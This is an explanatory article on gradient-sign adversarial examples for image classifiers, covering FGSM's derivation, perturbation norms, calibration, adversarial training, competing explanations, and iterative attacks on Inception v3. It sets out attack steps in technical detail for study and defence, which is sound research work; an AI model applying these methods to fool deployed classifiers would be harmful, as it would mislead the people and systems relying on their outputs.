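# Gradient-Sign Adversarial Examples and the Evaluation of Models by Their Most Confident Errors

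## Classifiers, confidence and small changes to the input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand kinds of animal and object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They output each answer with a number between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the degree of certainty.

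An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. They used a gradient-sign attack, which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

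Classifiers also make confident mistakes on unaltered photographs, and some researchers judge or compare models by those mistakes. Both practices rely on a few quantities, and most disagreements about what the results mean stem from how one of these quantities works.

### From pixels to a confidence

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 before passing the image to the network, so that they run from 0 to 1. A common input size for ImageNet networks is 224 by 224 pixels. With three values per pixel, a colour image of that size has 150,528 values.

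The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic. The weights, numbers set during training, determine what each layer does, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The simplest classifier has only one layer, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes such a classifier for a greyscale image of four pixels and three classes (cat, chicken and dog). Suppose the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3.

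Chicken has the highest score, but these are not probabilities. They add up to 3.5, and nothing stops a logit from being negative. The softmax function repairs this by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of class j = exp(logit j) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Here the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1. The probabilities are therefore 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The classifier predicts "chicken", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.69.

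Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to all three would change nothing. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable. Because of the exponential, modest differences produce extreme confidence. With two classes, a difference of 4.6 gives 99 per cent, and a difference of 9.2 gives 99.99 per cent. Confidence therefore measures how far apart the scores are, and a high value doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Given a photograph of a bicycle, the same classifier would still divide a total probability of 1 among cat, chicken and dog.

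### The loss and its two gradients

During training, the error in a prediction is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If the image above shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The loss falls towards zero as the true class's probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A classifier that puts 99 per cent on a wrong class leaves at most 1 per cent for the right one, so its loss is at least 4.6.

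The gradient of the loss lists, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes training and attack as two optimisation problems. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, within some limit, to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, and for an attack it continues to the pixels.

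In the one-layer classifier the two gradients are short enough to write out. Both start from the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the image shows a chicken, the correct answer is (0, 1, 0) and the difference is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Then:

slope for the weight joining pixel k to class j = (value of pixel k) × (difference for class j)

slope for pixel k = sum over classes of (weight joining pixel k to class j) × (difference for class j)

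Suppose the first pixel is black, with value 0, and its weights to cat, chicken and dog are 2, −1 and 0.5. All three weight slopes are then zero, so a training step on this image does not change those weights. But the pixel's own slope is 0.42 + 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.78, so an attacker can still raise the loss by roughly 0.008 by brightening the pixel by 0.01.

Changing one value slightly has a tiny effect, but an attacker can change all 150,528 values in a photograph at once. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the slope of the loss with respect to each value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the same amount in that direction. In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so they are reliable only near the original image. Mądry and colleagues give this as the reason a single step is often a poor way to find the highest loss within the limit on the size of the change.

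### How small is a small change?

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it across all the pixels together, and two measures are most common. The max norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes each of four pixel values by 0.01, the max norm of the change is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is 0.02.

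The gap between the max norm and the Euclidean norm widens with the size of the image. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks as models of the visual brain, used attacks of both kinds on 224-pixel colour images, with a max-norm limit of 3/255 and a Euclidean limit of 5. It paired these limits because changing all 150,528 values by 3/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 5 (more precisely, 4.6). But the two limits allow very different changes. A Euclidean limit of 4.6 would let an attacker turn twenty values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched, which might show up as a few bright specks. The max-norm limit rules out such specks because it allows only a faint change to each value.

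The max norm suits gradient-sign attacks because they move every pixel by the full amount allowed, the perturbation size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this norm by the precision of image files. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. This argument covers only very small ε, and most attacks that researchers now run use a larger one. For those attacks, the max norm rests on the weaker argument that a person would still give the picture the same label.

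An ε value means little unless the reader knows how the software scaled the pixels. Papers state ε on a scale of either 0 to 255 or 0 to 1, and an ε of 8 on the first is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. On the 0 to 1 scale, one brightness level is about 0.004, and an ε of 0.25 is about 64 levels, a quarter of the whole range, which is clearly visible. Some networks rescale their inputs in another way. In the panda example ε was 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

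### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the input gradient requires the network's weights. An attacker who has these and knows the network's design is a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker, but that the white-box case is studied because defences should be tested against the worst case.

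An attacker can construct adversarial examples without access to the model's weights. If the system returns confidences or logits, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only the label, the attacker can use methods that search along the boundary between two classes, and NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A third method, which needs little or no interaction with the target, is to train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another.

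An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific class chosen in advance. The untargeted attacker changes the input to increase the loss for the true class. The targeted attacker computes the loss as if the chosen class were the correct label and changes the input to decrease it. Targeted attacks are usually harder. The chicken image has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, so an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as cat closes its gap of 1.2. An attack aimed at dog has to close a gap of 1.9 and also overtake cat.

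These definitions have changed little in a decade. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) assumes an attacker with full white-box access, including knowledge of any defence, who may add a norm-limited change to the input but may not alter the training data or the weights. *VoteAlign* (2026) tests detectors of adversarial examples on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using untargeted white-box attacks with a max norm of at most 3/255. It counts only images that CLIP labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so that CLIP's ordinary mistakes are not attributed to the attack.

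### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a confidence of 99 per cent can be taken at face value only if about 99 per cent of the predictions made at that confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this agreement at every level of confidence.

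A few confident errors are not evidence of a defect, because even a calibrated model must make some. Of 1,000 predictions made with 99 per cent confidence, about ten will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the count will usually fall between four and sixteen, and the probability of no errors is about one in 23,000. A model that makes no errors in 1,000 such predictions is therefore almost certainly underconfident, which is also a failure of calibration.

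The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 50 of the 1,000 predictions at 99 per cent were wrong, that bin would have a gap of 0.04. The measure ignores the direction of the gap, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can get the same score.

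Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network of their day was far more confident than it was accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, whereas an older five-layer network was well calibrated. They explain this partly by the training loss. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident, and a large network has the capacity to do so. In one of their training runs, the network's probabilities on test images got worse as it overfitted the loss, even though its error rate on those images fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

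That finding no longer holds for many image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found several recent families both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8 per cent) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). If ConvNeXt is also underconfident in its most confident predictions, fewer than ten of every 1,000 predictions it makes at 99 per cent confidence should be wrong.

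A model's calibration depends on the images used to test it. When Hekler and colleagues moved from ImageNet to corrupted or unusual photographs, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, though ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely altered images. The ranking of network designs was different again on four sets of medical images. Calibration also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard calibration methods assume each image has a single correct label and count a prediction as correct if it matches. A "confident error" in this sense is a confident disagreement with whoever labelled the image, and some images allow more than one answer.

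Calibration is also measured as an average over images from some ordinary source, and an attacker does not pick images that way. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on photographs and still be wrong with 99 per cent confidence on every adversarial example made from them.

A successful gradient-sign attack proves that the model misclassifies some input within ε of a particular image. If the attack fails, the model may be robust near that image, or the search may have been poor. Even a calibrated model makes some high-confidence errors, so these errors are informative only through how far they exceed the expected number or what they have in common. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) focused on what they have in common. It calibrated every classifier before the search so that the errors found would be systematic and not a by-product of inflated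 confidence.

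## The fast gradient sign method on digits and photographs

The fast gradient sign method grew out of a much slower attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. For an image x and a target class t, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network assigns x + r to t and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

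c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, t)

The loss is the cross-entropy with t in place of the true class, and the constant c sets how heavily large changes are penalised. They ran the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS and searched over values of c until they found a small r that made the network predict t. Each adversarial example therefore took many passes through the network.

The search succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than two brightness levels. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, a small network misclassified every training image after a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified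 about half of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made against one network can fool another. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images and made adversarial examples against one of them. With the smallest workable changes to the images, these examples fooled the other network only 5.9 per cent of the time. With changes enlarged to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, they fooled it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. A quirk of one training set could not easily explain this transfer between networks.

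### Deriving the single step

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one calculation. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and η for the change to the image. Close to the image, the loss is approximately linear:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η, where g·η = g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible g·η while no single ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. Because the max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. Hence:

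η = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

A Euclidean limit gives a different answer, because a large change to one pixel then leaves less for the others. The attacker does best by spending most on the pixels with the steepest slopes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·η can never exceed the length of g times the length of η, and it reaches that maximum only when η points in the direction of g. The best step is therefore the raw gradient, rescaled to length ε:

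η = ε·g/‖g‖, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖

Suppose two pixels have slopes 0.4 and −0.3, and the limit is 0.1. The best step under the max norm is (0.1, −0.1), which gains 0.07. The best step under the Euclidean norm is (0.08, −0.06), which gains 0.05. The sign step gains more here only because the max norm allows a longer step. Shrunk to a Euclidean length of 0.1, it would gain 0.0495, slightly less than the step along the raw gradient. The better direction therefore depends on which norm limits the attacker.

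In practice the attack runs as follows:

1. Take an image with its true label, and choose ε.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get g.
4. Replace every value in g by its sign.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
6. Clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
7. Classify the new image and note the predicted class and its confidence.

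The 2014 formula omits the clipping step, although the earlier L-BFGS search kept pixels within their valid range. Clipping matters on MNIST because most pixels are blank background with value 0, and clipping cancels the change at any of these pixels where the sign is negative. An attack that clips is therefore somewhat weaker than one that doesn't at the same ε.

Up to the final check, the whole attack costs one forward and one backward pass, about as much as training on the image once.

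### Many small changes in one direction

A linear classifier shows how changes this small can matter. With two classes, the classifier needs only one logit, and the probability of the second class is 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the logit is −2. The second class has a probability of 0.12, so the classifier chooses the first.

If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, each pixel adds 0.005 to the logit, and together they add 5. The logit becomes 3, and the probability of the second class rises to 0.95. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, so the logit barely changes.

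The model's confidence in its error depends heavily on ε. In this example, an ε of 0.02 brings the logit exactly to zero, 0.05 gives 95 per cent confidence in the wrong class, and 0.1 gives 99.97 per cent. Average confidence on adversarial examples therefore depends on both the model and how far the attacker pushed the inputs past the decision boundary.

For a linear two-class model, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, which is such a model. Their classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which rose to 99 per cent at an ε of 0.25.

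### The results of 2014

The main experiments used softmax regression (the one-layer classifier) and maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The table also includes two models that resisted the attack better.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
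| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25. They defended this visible change by arguing that each pixel effectively records ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation.

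The panda misclassified as a "gibbon" is the paper's most famous result, but it has the least evidence behind it, since it concerns one photograph and comes with no error rate for ImageNet as a whole. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave GoogLeNet the pattern of signs by itself, which the network classified as "nematode" with 8.2 per cent confidence. The pattern therefore caused the "gibbon" error only in combination with the panda, not by looking like a gibbon to the network.

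### Comparing models by confidence on their errors

The last column of the table is an early example of judging models by how confident they are when wrong, which doesn't always rank them the same way as the error rate. Softmax regression misclassified nearly every attacked digit with moderate average confidence, while the maxout network misclassified fewer but with much higher confidence. Which model did worse depends on how the answers are used.

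The radial-basis network is the extreme case. It stores a centre for each class and scores an image by its distance from that centre. The score falls exponentially with distance, so an image far from every centre scores near zero for all ten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong.

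However, the 1.2 per cent is not on the same scale as the other figures. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10 per cent, whereas the radial-basis network scores each class separately and can give them all low scores.

Although the radial-basis network had low confidence in its errors, it still mislabelled more than half of the attacked digits, and its average confidence on clean digits was only 60.6 per cent. A user who ignored every answer below, say, 90 per cent would have discarded a great many ordinary digits along with the attacked ones. A radial-basis unit responds only near its centre. This keeps the network's confidence low under attack, but it also makes the network generalise poorly, because a shifted or slanted digit can lie far from the centre. Deeper networks built on the same principle made many errors even on their training set whenever they had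 enough of this behaviour to resist the attack. A useless classifier that gave every answer 1 per cent confidence would also score well in the last column.

The contrast between the models also appeared without any attack. Goodfellow and colleagues fed them 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50 per cent. A maxout network made such errors on 98.35 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent, while the radial-basis network made none.

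### Adversarial training

Because the new attack was so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it during training. For each training image they minimised the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on an adversarial example made from it with the current weights:

½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + ε·sign(g))

The adversarial examples change as the weights change, so the network keeps training on new ones. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training and brought a small network's MNIST error below 1.2 per cent, but their slow search for these examples made larger experiments impractical.

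Logistic regression shows what this training does. Call the margin the logit in favour of the true class, negative if the classifier is wrong. The worst change within ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which comes to 5 in the example with 1,000 pixels. The loss on the attacked image is then:

log(1 + exp(5 − margin))

With a margin of 2, the loss is about 3.05 on the perturbed image, against 0.13 on the clean one, so training strongly favours smaller weights or a larger margin. With a margin of 15, the loss is almost zero and this effect disappears. Ordinary L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the training loss, keeps pushing the weights towards zero whatever the margin. In the MNIST experiments, even a decay coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the maxout network with more than 5 per cent error on its training set,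 while adversarial training worked at an ε of 0.25.

Adversarial training modestly reduced a maxout network's test error on clean digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger network averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained instead with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, because random changes rarely align with the gradient.

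Adversarial examples made against the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 17.9 per cent for examples made against the trained network itself. Adversarial training had therefore removed most of the errors on both. But when the trained network misclassified its own adversarial examples, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent, so the remaining errors were hard to detect from its confidence. The 17.9 per cent measures resistance only to single-step attacks, and later networks trained on single-step examples failed against attacks with more steps.

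### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples resemble the rational numbers among the reals. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Adversarial examples might likewise be rare but lie close to every image, and deep networks might be complicated enough to have them because they are highly nonlinear.

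Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In such a network, many tiny changes can add up just as they do in the linear example.

They had several pieces of evidence for this. When they varied ε along the sign direction for one digit, the logits changed in long straight stretches and the wrong answers covered a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. Linearity also helped explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks all approximate the linear classifier that fits the same task, one direction should harm them all, and they should tend to make the same mistake. On adversarial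 examples made against a maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong class as the maxout network in 84.6 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 54.3 per cent for the much less linear radial-basis network.

They also tested two rival explanations for adversarial examples. If the errors came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should help, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the examples made against it. If the errors arose because classifiers never learn what real digits look like, a generative model, which does learn this, should resist them, but the one tested misclassified 97.5 per cent. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) still described the link between adversarial examples and linear behaviour as a widely held belief.

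Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument about dimension. They pointed out that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the logit it has to overcome. If each pixel in the linear example is replaced with four copies that keep its weight, an ε of 0.05 shifts the logit by 20 instead of 5. But the logit also starts at −8 instead of −2, so the ε needed to reverse the answer is still 0.02. They confirmed this by enlarging MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels. At both the original and enlarged sizes, making a linear classifier get 99 per cent of the digits wrong took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

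The objection holds when the extra pixels repeat the same evidence. But if the weights have no particular relation to the image, the terms of the logit partly cancel. The logit then grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so adding pixels makes the classifier easier to fool.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by shifting the right half past grey, where a person would change their answer too. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They also pointed out that even on MNIST, the change that fools a linear classifier is easy to see and resembles an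 average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the change that fooled GoogLeNet looks like noise.

### Tilted boundaries and brittle features

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes sit at +1 and −1 on a first coordinate, and a second coordinate is always close to zero. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. A classifier that adds ten times the second coordinate to the first gives the same answers on the data, because the second is so small. But its boundary is tilted and passes within 0.1 of each class, so an attacker can cross it by changing the second coordinate by about 0.1 and barely changing the first.

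A large tilt can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one of their calculations, the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the answers. They saw this kind of tilt in linear classifiers trained with too little regularisation (too weak a penalty on large weights) and concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, though, and the extension to deep networks is by analogy.

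In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that overfitting does not fully explain adversarial examples and that better training would not remove them, because the directions that attackers exploit often carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. They claim that ordinary image collections contain many useful features that are not robust.

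To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a small adversarial change that made a standard network predict a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the wrong class was chosen at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing.

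A second version provides stronger evidence. All images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would learn consistently wrong answers. The network still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Only the adversarial changes in the training images could have taught it those correct answers, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

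An example shows how this relates to boundary tilting. Suppose one feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.01 or −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both are normally distributed, the first alone gives the right class 84 per cent of the time and the second alone 98 per cent. A classifier trained for accuracy should rely mainly on the second, even though a change of 0.02 is enough to move that feature from one class's average to the other's. The resulting boundary is also tilted, but this tilt improves accuracy. Tanay and Griffin had allowed for this in their classification, which separates adversarial examples that come with a gain in accuracy from those that result from a needless tilt.

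Several researchers replied to Ilyas and colleagues. Gabriel Goh showed that with random wrong labels, the adversarial change can add a little visible, robust information to the training set. The version with fixed wrong labels guards against this, because relying on robust features there leads the network to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed and said they had never meant to claim otherwise, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. That claim is more modest than the original paper's title suggests, and the relabelling experiments support it well.

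It is less clear what the brittle features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many are small parts of things people also see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than hidden statistical artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned calling brittle features "useful". If they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

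Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit features and how many exploit bugs. They attacked one network and tested the resulting images on four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If the other four also changed their answers, the attack had probably altered a feature that all of them had learned. If their outputs hardly changed, it had found a bug in one set of weights. With very small perturbations, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs, while most of those with larger perturbations used features. When they deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer, slight random crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the correct answer about 86 per cent of the time. Under the same changes, examples from an ordinary iterative attack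 kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time.

The same experiments weaken another result from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features and reported that normal training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0 per cent at an ε of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained brittle features.

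### Proofs about random networks

Separate theoretical work studies untrained networks with random weights. Proofs from 2020 onwards showed that fully connected networks of this kind have adversarial examples very close to almost any input. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for convolutional networks, the type that researchers most often use for images. With probability at least 95 per cent over the random weights, a single step along the raw gradient reverses the network's choice between two classes, and the Euclidean length of that step stays below a constant regardless of image size.

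The image's own Euclidean norm, by contrast, grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the average change needed per pixel shrinks as images get larger. If the constant were the same for an MNIST digit and a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the change needed per pixel would be about fourteen times smaller for the photograph. This assumes that the weights are unrelated to the image, in which case Tanay and Griffin's objection about dimension does not apply.

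The proof relies on the network being almost linear near the image. The network's output is a single number whose sign decides the class, and with high probability its absolute value is at most some constant a. The gradient's length is at least another constant, C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more, and following the gradient for the full distance changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Daniely and Mehalel need a further argument to show that one straight step is enough.

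The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen too quickly. It does not cover ReLU networks, though the two authors expect the result to extend to them. An untrained network has not overfitted or learned brittle features, so its vulnerability can come only from its architecture and the size of its input. This supports a version of the linear explanation for random networks but does not settle the cause in trained ones, because their weights depend on the data and the relabelling experiments suggest that learned features also contribute.

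## How perturbation size and target class change the mistakes on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested FGSM on Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet. They attacked all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not see in training, and varied ε from 2 to 128 brightness levels out of 255. They also tested two iterative attacks of their own, which take many small sign steps instead of one large one.

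### Two iterative attacks

The basic iterative method starts from the original photograph and repeats one update:

next image = clip(current image + α × sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class, recomputed at every step. The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1, so each step moves every value by one brightness level. They took either ε + 4 or 1.25 × ε steps, whichever was smaller, which gives 5 steps at an ε of 4, 20 steps at 16 and 132 steps at 128. A value needs ε steps in one direction to reach the limit, so this rule of thumb allows only a few extra steps. It kept the computation manageable for so many images.

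In the iterative attacks, the gradient's sign for a given value can flip from one step to the next. At an ε of 16, a value that moves up in 17 of the 20 steps and down in the other three ends at most 14 levels from where it started. FGSM moves every value by the full 16, unless it reaches 0 or 255 first. The iterative attacks therefore produce a finer pattern, and many values change by less than ε.

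The iterative least-likely-class method is a targeted attack, aimed at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original photograph:

next image = clip(current image − α × sign(h))

Here h is the gradient of the loss for that class, and the minus sign makes the loss fall. The step size and the number of steps are the same as before.

### Accuracy as ε grows

Even at an ε of 2, FGSM halved Inception v3's top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring, fell by about 40 per cent. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until an ε of 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. A second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives top-1 figures for the smaller values of ε. The rows come from Inception v3 networks after different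 amounts of training, so the accuracy without an attack varies slightly.

| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

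The flat stretch shows that the sign direction computed at the original photograph soon stops being a good one. If the loss kept rising along that direction, as it does in a linear model, FGSM would do steadily more damage as ε grew. FGSM also cannot stop early, so at an ε of 16 it moves every value 16 levels, even if a move of 2 would have fooled the network and a move of 16 does not. The single step towards the least likely class gets weaker between 8 and 16. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen logits change in long straight stretches when they varied ε for one digit, but Inception v3 evidently responds less linearly on photographs.

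The fall beyond an ε of 32 has a different cause. Kurakin and colleagues note that large one-step changes destroy the content of the photograph, so people cannot recognise it either. At an ε of 128, any value that moves up ends in the upper half of the brightness range, and any value that moves down ends in the lower half, whatever it was before. The attacker's pattern then determines the broad light and dark areas of the image, so the network's failure to recognise a hamster under it is not evidence of a weakness.

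The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM up to an ε of about 48, then stopped improving. The number of steps rose with ε, so the curve combines the effects of both, but neither helped much past the first few levels. At an ε of 16, the model still classified about a quarter of the photographs correctly under the basic method. The least-likely-class attack, with the same ε and number of steps, left less than 1 per cent of all photographs correctly classified, so nearly all of that quarter had adversarial examples within the limit that the basic method failed to find.

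This result is surprising because targeted attacks are normally harder than untargeted ones. But the table counts any wrong answer as a success and does not show how often the network chose the attacker's target class.

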